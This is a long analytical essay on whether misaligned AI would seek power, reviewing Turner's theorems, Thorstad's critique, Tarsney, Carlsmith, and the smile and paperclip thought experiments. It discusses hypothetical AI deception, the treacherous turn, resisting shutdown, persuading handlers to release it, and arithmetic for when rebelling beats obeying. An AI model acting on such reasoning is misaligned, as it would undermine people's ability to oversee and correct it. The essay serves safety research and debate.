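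The conjecture depends heavily on the first claim. Turner defines catastrophe as a loss of the ability to get what one wants, so every catastrophe for humanity is almost by definition a loss of human power. But an asteroid destroys human power without anyone gaining it, and an AI might do the same. The conjecture therefore also requires that planners rarely have a reason to destroy people's prospects unless they want what people have. In the earlier example with goods a and b, the AI was able to use up b without taking control from anyone only because it held all ten units from the start.

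Turner later warned that he had been wrong to treat a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. In training, a reward is a signal that strengthens some of the network's internal habits and weakens others, and he now compares it to a setting for how much the network should learn from each example. A trained system may never represent the reward or try to obtain it. The theorems describe which plans are best according to a reward function, but that doesn't tell us what a network trained on those rewards will do. For example, the agent whose designers rewarded it for reaching the coin learned to run to the end of the level instead.

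### Penalizing gains in power

If the conjecture is right, developers might prevent catastrophe by removing an AI's incentive to gain power, even if its goal is still wrong. That would help because it may be impossible to write down everything people care about, as the results on incomplete proxies suggest. But the conjecture does not guarantee that this would work. As one reader put it to Turner, people on the Moon without equipment die from lack of oxygen, but giving them oxygen would not keep them alive. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe even if some other cause would take its place once developers removed it.

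Turner's proposed method, the attainable-utility penalty, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of additional goals if it tried. Designers pick these goals, which need not be related to the task. At each step, the method compares how well the agent could achieve them after its intended action with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. It multiplies the size of the difference by a weight that the designers choose and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. The agent therefore loses reward for destroying its own options as well as for expanding them.

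Suppose that in the small case, doing nothing leads to the single end state, and that the penalty is simplified to the weight times 0.25, the POWER gained from the other choice. The agent now makes the other choice only if the best of the three end states it leads to beats the single one by more than the penalty.

| Weight on the penalty | Penalty | Share of goals for which the agent still takes the choice with more power |
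|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.25, half of all goals still give the agent a reason to take the larger set. Only a penalty of 1, the largest possible difference in reward, removes the incentive entirely, and at that weight the agent does nothing but wait. The penalty applies equally to good and bad goals, so it also stops an agent whose designers wanted one of the three end states. The choice of weight is therefore a tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

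In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner reports that the method made agents act conservatively and keep options open, both in toy grid worlds and in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. These tests show that a general penalty can discourage damage that nobody listed in advance, but not that it would restrain a system able to reason about the penalty. The penalty is a proxy for power, and a capable optimizer might gain influence in ways that the designers' additional goals don't measure.

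A penalty on changes in power would also do little to prevent direct harm. Carlsmith's grid controller could keep sending electricity only to town A while its own abilities stayed the same, and a chatbot could flatter distressed users without getting better at achieving other goals. The penalty would not reduce the power a system already has, either. How much safety it could provide therefore depends on whether Turner is right that people can recover from the harm that remains.

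### Thorstad's critique

These arguments assume that most agents would seek power strongly enough to be dangerous. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown this, and separates three claims that writers often conflate. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the further claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

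Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals will often reject a useful means to one of them because it conflicts too much with the others. An argument that AI systems will cause a catastrophe by seeking power must therefore show both that power would be useful to them and that they would care so little about other things that they would ruin humanity to get it.

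According to the informal argument, AI systems will seek power because training will produce misaligned systems. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but thinks its degree is crucial. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little negative weight, or one that could achieve so much of some other goal that the gain would outweigh the disempowerment.

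Thorstad doubts that the standard examples show anything so extreme. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, which rejected the plan and explained that its purpose would be to save lives. He also thinks that broader training narrows the range of bad generalizations, so a language model is much less likely than a simple game-playing agent to mistake collecting keys for the purpose of a game about opening chests.

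GPT-4o's reply is limited evidence. It shows that a model can recognise the wrong answer when a person asks about it directly, but a system can know what people disapprove of and still act on other goals. Thorstad had already distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he granted that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would lack the motivation, but objected that authors tended to assume it. His doubts about the examples remain a valid criticism of generalising from toy agents to advanced ones. Experiments are needed to find out how language models act when they have the opportunity to gain power.

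Thorstad's main objections to Turner's theorems concern what the theorems prove, how easily designers could avoid the problem, and whether counting goals predicts anything.

On the first point, Thorstad argues that the theorems establish less than the argument needs. The formula defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to help humanity or save whales also has reason to seek it. The results on shutdown would explain why an AI already intent on disempowering people would resist being switched off, but not why it would want to disempower them in the first place. Keeping options open doesn't clearly favour disempowering people either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

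In the objection about design, designers replace the single shutdown state with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of connected, harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, so the shutdown problem has an easy solution. Turner's defenders could reply that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would prefer, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

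The 75 percent figure in the small case also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we describe the case's single end state as ten slightly different end states and draw a reward for each separately, the first choice becomes best for ten goals in thirteen, although the situation is the same.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent with a particular goal from what is true of most shuffled goals. He uses himself as an example, saying he would help an elderly woman across the street rather than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make him harm her, since there are many harmful things he could do. But that does not mean he avoided being a robber by luck, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made the shuffled values unlikely. An AI's goals would also come from a particular training process, and he thinks even imperfect moral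 learning could reliably steer a very capable system away from disempowering humanity.

Bales and colleagues report a similar point, originally from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which training, human intentions and technical limits will constrain. They add that this point also counts against some of the critics. Gallow's negative results assume that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, so anyone who rejects that assumption in the theorems should also reject it in Gallow's results, since results about random goals can neither establish nor refute a claim about trained ones.

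### A more general defence

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is the best formal reply to this kind of scepticism, and responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper. Tarsney agrees that earlier theorems relied on narrow assumptions, namely an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time and an environment with a particular structure. He instead uses a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent may rank the outcomes in any way, and Tarsney assumes only that it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

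He draws the agent's ranking of outcomes at random to represent ignorance about its goal. The conditions on the draw are mild: no outcome is more likely than any other to be valuable, and no range of possible goals has zero probability. He then asks whether such an agent is more likely than not to pursue power, and proves that power is a convergent goal under several definitions, though to different degrees.

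Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options, so in many situations knowing that agents tend to seek power does not help us predict what they will do. In one example, the possible outcomes are A, B, C and D. The safe option lets the agent choose between A and B. The risky option gives it an 80 percent chance of being able to choose among A, B and C and a 20 percent chance of ending up with D.

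Suppose first that the agent cares about only one outcome, which is worth 1 while the others are worth 0, and that we don't know which one it is. On average the safe option is worth 0.5 and the risky one 0.65, so the wider choice justifies the risk. Suppose instead that the agent only wants to avoid one bad outcome, which is worth 0, and is equally happy with the rest, which are worth 1. The safe option always lets it avoid the bad outcome, so it is worth 1, while the risky option is worth 0.95. Whether the agent has reason to gamble for more options therefore depends on whether it is ambitious or easily satisfied, so we can't tell which option offers more useful power without knowing something about the kind of goal it has.

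The difficulty disappears when power is absolute, because an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. These agents matter most for existential catastrophe, so his result supports the worry where it is most serious but gives less guidance about weaker systems.

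Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe. He says one must also show that developers cannot be confident they have trained out the tendency to seek power before deployment, and that a highly capable AI that valued power would endanger humanity. He is unsure how hard alignment will be. He therefore only partly answers Thorstad's objection about particular goals. Tarsney gives a reason to expect the tendency in an agent whose goals we don't know, whereas Thorstad thinks we will know a good deal about the goals of carefully trained systems. They disagree largely about how reliably training shapes what a system values, which a theorem about random goals cannot settle.

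### When seeking power pays

One of Carlsmith's own reservations, raised by his grid example, is that a capable planner might never consider seeking power, just as most people rarely consider plans that involve murder. But he observes that murder would defeat most people's aims, since they object to it and would suffer for it. He expects people would consider it far more often if it consistently served their ends, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless place. An AI with a flawed goal would be closer to the sociopath's case, because power would help it achieve that goal. Carlsmith also lists this part of his argument among the places where abstractions are most likely to mislead, because someone might use a weak notion of planning to argue that AI systems will plan and a strong one to argue that planners will seek power.

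In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith explains in more detail when an AI would seek power. It must plan, act on its plans, stick to them long enough to carry them out, and consider a plan that involves what he calls going rogue. It must also care about consequences in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from stealing computing resources, but one asked to help a company grow over five years would. He thinks that existing agents already meet many of these conditions, and that companies are working towards the rest because people want capable assistants and employees.

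Finally, the AI must prefer its best plan for going rogue to its best plan for behaving. This preference depends on how satisfied it would be if it behaved, how much it values what power would bring, how much it objects to the steps needed to gain power, how much it fears failure, and how likely it is to succeed.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million but must live abroad under a false name, and she thinks her chances are about even. If her present life is worth 60 on some scale, success 100 and failure 0, and her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 10 whether or not she succeeds, then the attempt is worth 50 minus 10, or 40. That is less than 60, so she stays honest. If she had the same values but were certain to succeed, the attempt would be worth 90 and she would do it.

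The same reasoning limits what the POWER calculation can predict, because many goals can favour more power while few favour it enough to justify a small risk. Compare a position with 99 possible end states and one with 999, again with uniform rewards. About 91 percent of goals favour the larger set, but the average best reward rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. A 1 percent chance of getting no reward from the larger set would therefore cancel its average advantage.

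Carlsmith thinks that much of the older literature made the step from a wrong goal to seeking power look easier than it is by imagining a superintelligent AI that could take over the world by many different routes with almost no risk of failure. If such an AI objected to one route, it could probably find another. Very weak instrumental convergence would then be enough, because the AI would need only a slight preference for the world it could bring about with total control over the one it would get by behaving.

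This partly answers Thorstad. He is right that agents do not usually pursue useful things regardless of what they must give up, but an AI in that position might have to give up little. It would still need to be willing to disempower people, and a strong enough objection to that result could stop it, just as Thorstad's own values would stop him if someone offered him control of the world. By contrast, a system trained to have inhibitions about lying or violence might find a way to disempower people that involved neither.

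Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could have such an overwhelming advantage, especially if capabilities rise very quickly. He considers it far from certain because other advanced systems would already exist, some of them guarding against it, and rival developers might be close behind. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which people stay in control only because their safeguards hold or their AI systems choose not to seek power. Several weaker systems, possibly including those meant to guard against the others, might act together or each stop following instructions independently.

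Developers can try to make an AI less likely to seek power. They can try to give it better motives, use security and monitoring to make an attempt less likely to succeed, and make good behaviour more rewarding by the AI's own standards. A company discourages theft in much the same way, by hiring honest people, locking the accounts and paying decent salaries, without relying entirely on any one of these. Such measures could keep an AI with a flawed goal from seeking power even when nobody has found the flaw, provided the AI cannot get round them.

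## What the smile and paperclip examples show

In both of the field's best-known thought experiments, the AI has a wrong goal and the writers assume that nobody can stop it. One AI makes people smile by paralysing their faces, which fulfils its goal in a way nobody wanted. The other takes control of everything and turns the planet into paperclips. The original texts therefore do not support treating the first only as an example of direct harm from a misspecified goal and the second only as an example of harm through acquired power.

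### The smile-maximizer

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and human unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard hoped this would produce machines with an unconditional love for all humans.

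Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, criticized the plan in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He asked whether a network trained on smiles would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, he argued, an AI built on it that "possessed the power" might cover the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quoted the passage and called it drama. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face, and that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference.

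Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two images apart is easy, but deciding which of them counts as a smile is a different problem. He imagined training data with three smiles marked as positive and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. One rule that fits these data accepts only human smiles. Another also accepts molecular smiley faces, and it fits equally well because none appeared in training. The data cannot show which rule the designers wanted. He illustrated this with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about an army project that trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's, because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

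Yudkowsky thought the right answer seemed obvious to Hibbard only because Hibbard already knew what he wanted the AI to do. Someone sorting artworks might just as readily say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

He then supposed that the AI had successfully learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was superintelligent and had its own nanotechnology, it could wire faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce them. A reader of the essay added that an AI that valued every smile equally would care very little about the programmers' own smiles, because they would be a tiny fraction of the total it could make later. It would please the programmers mainly to keep their trust.

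In the galaxy of smiley faces, the AI has learned the wrong idea of a smile, while in the world of permanent smiles it has the right idea, but smiles are a poor proxy for happiness. Hibbard's point about accurate recognition addresses only the first mistake. In 2004 he revised his plan so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness, and Yudkowsky objected that an AI could also mass-produce things that resembled agreement.

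Bostrom used smiles again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an example of perverse instantiation, his term for fulfilling a goal literally in a way that defeats its purpose. A commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) follows his argument through several attempts to repair the goal. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles, because that is more efficient than telling jokes. If the designers forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each repair rules out a method the designers have thought of but leaves others available.

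### The paperclip maximizer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that artificial minds need not share human desires, so a superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later described how a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing such a machine's goal system, leading it to start turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

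In the 2014 book, Bostrom uses the paperclip AI as a case of infrastructure profusion, his term for turning ever more of the world into equipment that serves a goal. In another of his examples, an AI asked to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, might rebuild the solar system as "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

Bostrom argued that asking for a fixed number of paperclips would not solve the problem. A sensible AI would never be completely certain that it had made a million, since its senses or its count might be wrong, so it would keep making more or keep checking. In the version that AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells, the AI converts the whole solar system into equipment for counting its million paperclips more accurately. According to the IEET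 commentary, Bostrom also doubted that telling the AI to stop once it was 95 percent sure would work, because it might choose a method of reaching 95 percent that people would find unnatural.

Yudkowsky, who was also writing about paperclips in 2003, gives a different account of what the example was meant to show. A contributor to the online discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* traced one of his mentions to a mailing-list message of 11 March that year. According to a historical note in AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, he meant that people had given the AI some other goal, and that its internal processes had settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. The example was renamed to reflect this, and the AI now fills the universe with worthless molecular squiggles. Most readers imagine instead that someone told the AI to make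 paperclips. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the example, and called the lesson they drew from it "false and not valuable".

In *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, John asks an AI named Mary for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali. She ignores him and makes paperclips, because some quirk of her design and training data has left her liking them. Writers on alignment call this inner misalignment. If John had instead asked for the wrong thing, they would call it outer misalignment. Once the AI has the goal of making paperclips, it has the same reasons to gather steel and avoid being switched off, whichever kind of misalignment produced the goal.

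### Why the AI in these examples is already too strong to stop

Bostrom calls catastrophes of this kind malignant failures. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines them as failures in which a project to build superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant part of the book, lists two features they share. Humanity gets no second try, and the developers must have succeeded at a great deal, because they have built an agent of unprecedented competence, whereas many other failures produce a machine that doesn't do much.

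Bostrom also assumes that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can overcome anyone who tries to stop it. He made a similar assumption in 2003, writing that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled" and could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere. In the Oxford University Press interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he described the paperclip AI as "powerful enough to get its way". Yudkowsky attached the same condition to his remark about the smiley faces.

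The AI need not start out so strong. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an extract from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at this, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. If people can still stop it, it may hide the idea until they no longer can. Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn. He adds that an AI that expected its replacement to have a similar goal might not even try to survive. It might malfunction in a way that reassured its engineers, so that they would trust the next system more.

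In the sponsor's case, the same goal leads a weak AI to provide good service and a strong one to use electrodes. The goal was wrong from the start, but the sponsor would have had little reason to complain while the AI had few options.

### Two tests

We can separate the contribution of the goal from that of power by changing one and holding the other fixed. The power test limits the AI to power that people gave it and can take back. If the catastrophe no longer happens, it depended on the AI gaining or keeping power. The goal-swap test gives the AI a different goal that uses as many resources. If people fare much the same, the particular goal made little difference.

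Under the power test, an AI that can only tell jokes on a screen cannot paralyse anyone, and the worst it does may resemble GPT-4o's flattery. An AI that a clinic has put in charge of injections could paralyse patients' faces, which would be a terrible crime or accident but would not end civilisation. A paperclip AI confined to one factory would waste steel and perhaps bankrupt its owner. The Riemann machine would occupy the computers it had been given until someone reclaimed them.

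Under the goal-swap test, replacing paperclips with staples makes no difference to the people whose planet the AI is dismantling. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Replacing smiles on human faces with staples does make a difference, because an AI whose goal is smiles needs faces and so may keep people alive in a dreadful condition, while an AI whose goal is staples has no use for people.

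Russell's coffee-fetching robot would have the same reason to stay switched on if its owner had asked for tea.

| Example | With only the power people gave it, does the AI still cause a catastrophe? | With another goal that uses as many resources, does the harm change? |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles on human faces | No, unless people gave it access to nearly everyone's body | Yes, because most other goals do not require living people |
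| Tiny molecular smiley faces | No | Hardly |
| As many paperclips as possible | No, it overproduces | Hardly |
| Exactly one million paperclips | No, it wastes effort on checking | Hardly, if the new goal also rewards ever greater certainty |
| Riemann hypothesis machine | No, it ties up the computers it has | Hardly |
| Coffee-fetching robot | No, its owner switches it off | Hardly, because any errand requires it to stay on |

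### Where the tests give unclear answers

The power test depends on deciding what people gave the AI. Suppose a company lets an AI manage its money and expand its paperclip business. The AI uses its profits to buy mines, steelworks and power stations, all legally and within its instructions. If the owners are content, it has not acquired power against anyone's wishes, although it now controls far more than they handed over. If they later try to stop it and it moves the money out of reach, it is clearly keeping power against their wishes, even though it made the purchases that allowed this while everyone approved.

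Persuasion also makes it hard to say whether an AI took power or was given it. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. If it lied to them, it seems fair to say that it took power. This is less clear if it convinced them with honest arguments that they later regretted accepting.

The goal-swap test has problems of its own, because an AI might use the same resources after a takeover under either of two goals, yet have very different reasons to attempt the takeover. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the value of the unlimited paperclip goal as proportional to the number of paperclips and how long each one lasts. Suppose, ignoring how long they last, that an obedient AI would make a trillion (10¹²) paperclips, a successful takeover would yield 10²⁷, and a failed one would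 yield none. The AI can expect more paperclips from rebelling than from obeying whenever its chance of success exceeds one in 10¹⁵. At a chance of one in a trillion, it can expect a thousand times as many.

The AI that wants exactly one million paperclips is much more cautious. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9999 percent sure of the count. Seizing more equipment could raise this to 99.9999999 percent, but people may fight back and destroy the paperclips. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, seizing the equipment lowers the AI's chance of meeting its goal to about 99.9 percent. It is worth the risk only if that chance is below about one in a million. Bostrom's fixed-number argument therefore relies much more than his original example on the AI being almost impossible to stop. A limited goal would be real protection against an AI that people could still resist, but perhaps very little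 against one they could not.

Some swaps would remove the harm. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing people might use as much matter as the paperclip AI, but most of us would welcome the change unless the AI was willing to sacrifice the present population to make room. Swapping paperclips for staples, squiggles or long calculations hardly changes the harm, because an AI with any of these goals would give no weight to whether people survive. The test doesn't show that an AI's goal is unimportant.

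### Killing people to win and killing them for materials

In the interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom gave the paperclip AI two reasons to kill people. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it could make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies. The first reason concerns power, because the AI kills to overcome resistance. The second would apply even if people couldn't resist, because the AI would be using them as raw material.

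Either motive alone could lead an AI to cause harm. An AI that got all its steel from asteroids might still attack people who could shut it down. An AI with no motive to avoid shutdown might still dismantle a continent for steel if nobody shut it down in time. Making an AI indifferent to shutdown would remove its reason to fight the people who could shut it down, but they would still have to do so before it did too much damage.

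The atoms in human bodies are probably the least important part of this argument. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI would gain almost nothing by killing them for materials. The resources people need to live are far greater and more useful. A machine that covered farmland with factories, or took most of the world's energy, could kill nearly everyone without intending to. The IEET commentary's version of Bostrom's argument covers this case, because it describes humans as either made of useful resources or dependent on them.

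Deaths of this sort have something in common with both routes. Under the definitions used here, the harm came through acquired power, because the AI had to gain control of the farmland against people's wishes. But the killing is a side effect of pursuing a goal that leaves people out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The robot in that model, however, never had to take control from anyone.

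### The objection that a superintelligence would know what we meant

Many people share Hibbard's suspicion that the examples are incoherent, because an AI clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that nobody who asks for smiles wants paralysed faces. Bostrom agrees that it may well understand this, but replies that its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind. In a passage from his book quoted in the IEET commentary, he writes that "the AI will care about what we meant only instrumentally". Knowing the programmers' intentions would help it pretend to share them until they could no longer interfere.

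People can also understand an intention without acting on it. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature intended a rule to do and use that knowledge to help a client avoid it.

A paperclip maximizer has reason to keep its goal, however intelligent it is, because it judges any change to that goal by how many paperclips would result, and a machine that had lost interest in paperclips would make fewer of them. Keith Henson suggested otherwise in a 2004 mailing list message, which Yudkowsky (2004) quoted and answered in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Henson wrote that an AI that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, move on to report covers, and finally question whether to stick papers together at all. Bostrom had applied the same reasoning about goal changes to a friendly superintelligence in 2003. He argued that it could be relied on not to get rid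 of its friendliness deliberately, just as a friend who really cares about you will not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you.

The reply answers the charge of incoherence, since a machine can understand a wish without wanting to grant it. It does not show how likely developers are to build a machine that understands their wishes so well but cares so little about them, and there are several reasons to doubt that trying to build a helpful machine would normally have this result.

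Designers could make people's intentions the goal. Bostrom proposed something close to this in 2003, when he wrote that we could enlist a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, which would reduce the danger of careless wording. The designers would first have to get the AI to care about their real intentions, and they might fail at that for the same reasons they might fail with smiles. But they would have to get only one thing right instead of foreseeing every way a request could go wrong.

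In the discussion below *Superintelligence 12*, a reader proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that if the AI cannot grasp the second half of this instruction, there is no reason to think it can grasp the first. That is a fair point against stories in which an AI interprets half a sentence perfectly and the rest absurdly. But the second half is harder to teach, because people rarely disagree about whether something is a paperclip, while what counts as disturbing the world depends on many values and on situations nobody has met yet. Yudkowsky's argument about smiles is strongest for concepts like disturbing the world.

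The order in which a machine learns things also matters. Under Hibbard's plan, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness, and developers would hard-wire the result into later machines before those had any deeper understanding of people. Language models instead learn a great deal about human concepts from text before developers train them to behave well. A model therefore already has some idea of what people mean by help when developers try to give it the goal of being helpful. This ought to make the right goal easier to reach, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt it.

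According to AI Frontiers, large language models mostly seem to have vaguely human-like goals in conversation, and do not appear to be maximizers, because they learned by imitating people. AI Frontiers warns that this may not last, because developers now also train models to produce correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This training resembles how AlphaZero learned to play board games with strategies that people found strange, and it could move models back towards the behaviour that the older arguments predicted.

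The IEET commentary observes that Bostrom's claims about the treacherous turn create significant epistemic problems. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, then good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is safe, and someone who fears the worst need never change their mind because of how a system acts. The possibility is still real, since human fraudsters also behave well until it suits them. But we cannot tell from the thought experiment alone how much to worry.

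### Three ways to read the paperclip case

Some people read the paperclip maximizer as a story about power. The goal-swap test supports this reading, as does Bostrom's remark to Oxford University Press that most final goals would lead to humanity's destruction if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. On this reading, the paperclips are a joke, chosen to show that a goal with no malice in it could be dangerous. But Bostrom doubted that confinement would hold, and thought the best safeguard was to give the AI philanthropic values rather than to limit its power. He expected a superintelligence with those values to be just as powerful and to help eliminate disease and poverty.

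Others read the paperclip example as a warning about choosing goals carefully. Bostrom's words in 2003 support this reading, since he blamed a mistake by the programmers and warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence. But this reading makes the problem look easier to avoid than it is. A reader may conclude that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such an order, though in Yudkowsky's version nobody gave it. A contributor to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* worried that people who rightly dismiss the story may also dismiss the risk.

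The texts are best read as describing a sequence in which the AI's goal gives it a reason to acquire power. This explains why the tests seem to support different conclusions. Removing the extra power prevents the catastrophe, and so does replacing the paperclip goal with one that gives enough weight to people, because either change breaks the sequence.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain at length why an AI might have a strange goal and what it could do with unlimited power, but they say much less about how it would get that power from people who were trying to keep it. AI Alignment Forum offers two possibilities. The AI might repeatedly improve its own intelligence because a cleverer machine makes more paperclips, which would require self-improvement to be fast and rewarding. Or, if society already relied heavily on automation, the first fairly general AI might take over the rest with some relatively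 narrow trick.

The smile-maximizer goes through the same steps, but the result need not be extinction. People could live on for centuries with electrodes in their heads, unable to stop smiling, and that would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

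## Why harm without added power might be contained

A paperclip AI that never gets beyond one factory wastes steel while the rest of the world carries on. Carlsmith thinks something similar holds for wrong goals in general, which is why he singles out power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. His argument takes up only a few sentences of his report and comes down to three claims:

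- An AI that does not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but the power it already has makes that harm easier to limit.
- Such an AI will not try to keep its power when people try to stop it.
- It is therefore much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential.

Carlsmith does not rule out that an AI with no tendency to seek power could cause an existential catastrophe, so one exception would not refute him. It matters more how likely such exceptions are and whether people could prevent them.

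An AI that does not seek power will, by definition, not resist correction. Carlsmith counts protection against shutdown as a form of power, so an AI that fought correction would be seeking power, and the argument would not apply to it. The claims that the harm will be limited and that people will correct the AI in time are empirical and could be false.

### Accidents and adversaries

Carlsmith contrasts ordinary accidents with the harm a power-seeking AI could do. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it isn't trying to spread. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith made the same point about a plane crash: "The plane crashes and then it sits there having crashed." An AI that sought power would work against the clean-up, perhaps with more skill than the people doing it.

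Trial and error works better when there is no adversary. A crew dealing with contamination can try one method, measure the result and try another, and the contamination does not learn from failed attempts. Against an adversary, a failed attempt may reveal the crew's plans or give the adversary time to prepare. Tests before a disaster also become less reliable, because an adversary may try to look safer than it is. Carlsmith notes that planes can be dangerous but never do this during an inspection.

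Carlsmith says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical tiny machines that copy themselves) resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, although they lack its agency and intelligence. Elsewhere he compares such an AI to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, because both become harder to contain as they spread.

The virus illustrates his argument but is also a problem for it. It has no plans and does not know that anyone is trying to stop it, yet people might fail to contain it. So a harm with no adversary behind it will stay small only if it stays in one place or spreads more slowly than people can respond.

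### How an AI's share of resources limits the harm

The earlier example with two goods, a and b, shows when limited power limits harm. Suppose the AI now controls only k of the ten units and still spends them all on a, while people spend the remaining 10 − k units as they think best. Welfare is still ln a + ln b.

If the AI has three units, people can spend two on a and five on b. The total is then five of each, which is what they would have chosen without the AI. People can fully offset the AI's wrong goal as long as k is no more than 5. If k is greater than 5, the AI alone produces too much a, and people do best by spending everything they have on b. Welfare is then ln k + ln(10 − k).

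| Units the AI controls (k) | a and b if people adjust | Welfare if people adjust | Welfare if people keep splitting their own units evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| 6 | 6 and 4 | 3.18 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 and 0.1 | -0.01 | -0.70 |

The AI's goal is equally wrong in every row of the table. With half the resources, the AI does no harm to people who adjust, and with six units it lowers their welfare by only 0.04. Going from 9 units to 9.9 lowers people's welfare more than going from none to 9. An AI that sought power would be trying to gain more units, which is why Carlsmith worries about it more than about an AI that keeps to the resources people give it.

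The last column shows what happens if people don't notice. When k is 5, they lose 0.29 that they could have kept by changing their own spending.

The illustration assumes that people know what the AI is doing, can move their units freely, and agree on what they want. It also assumes that the AI's share stays fixed and that the ten units are available again in the next period, so a bad choice now doesn't leave less for later. People who had come to rely on the AI might also have lost the skills they need to adjust. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a model of AI in financial markets, treats this loss of skills as a reason why reliance on similar systems is harder to end than to begin.

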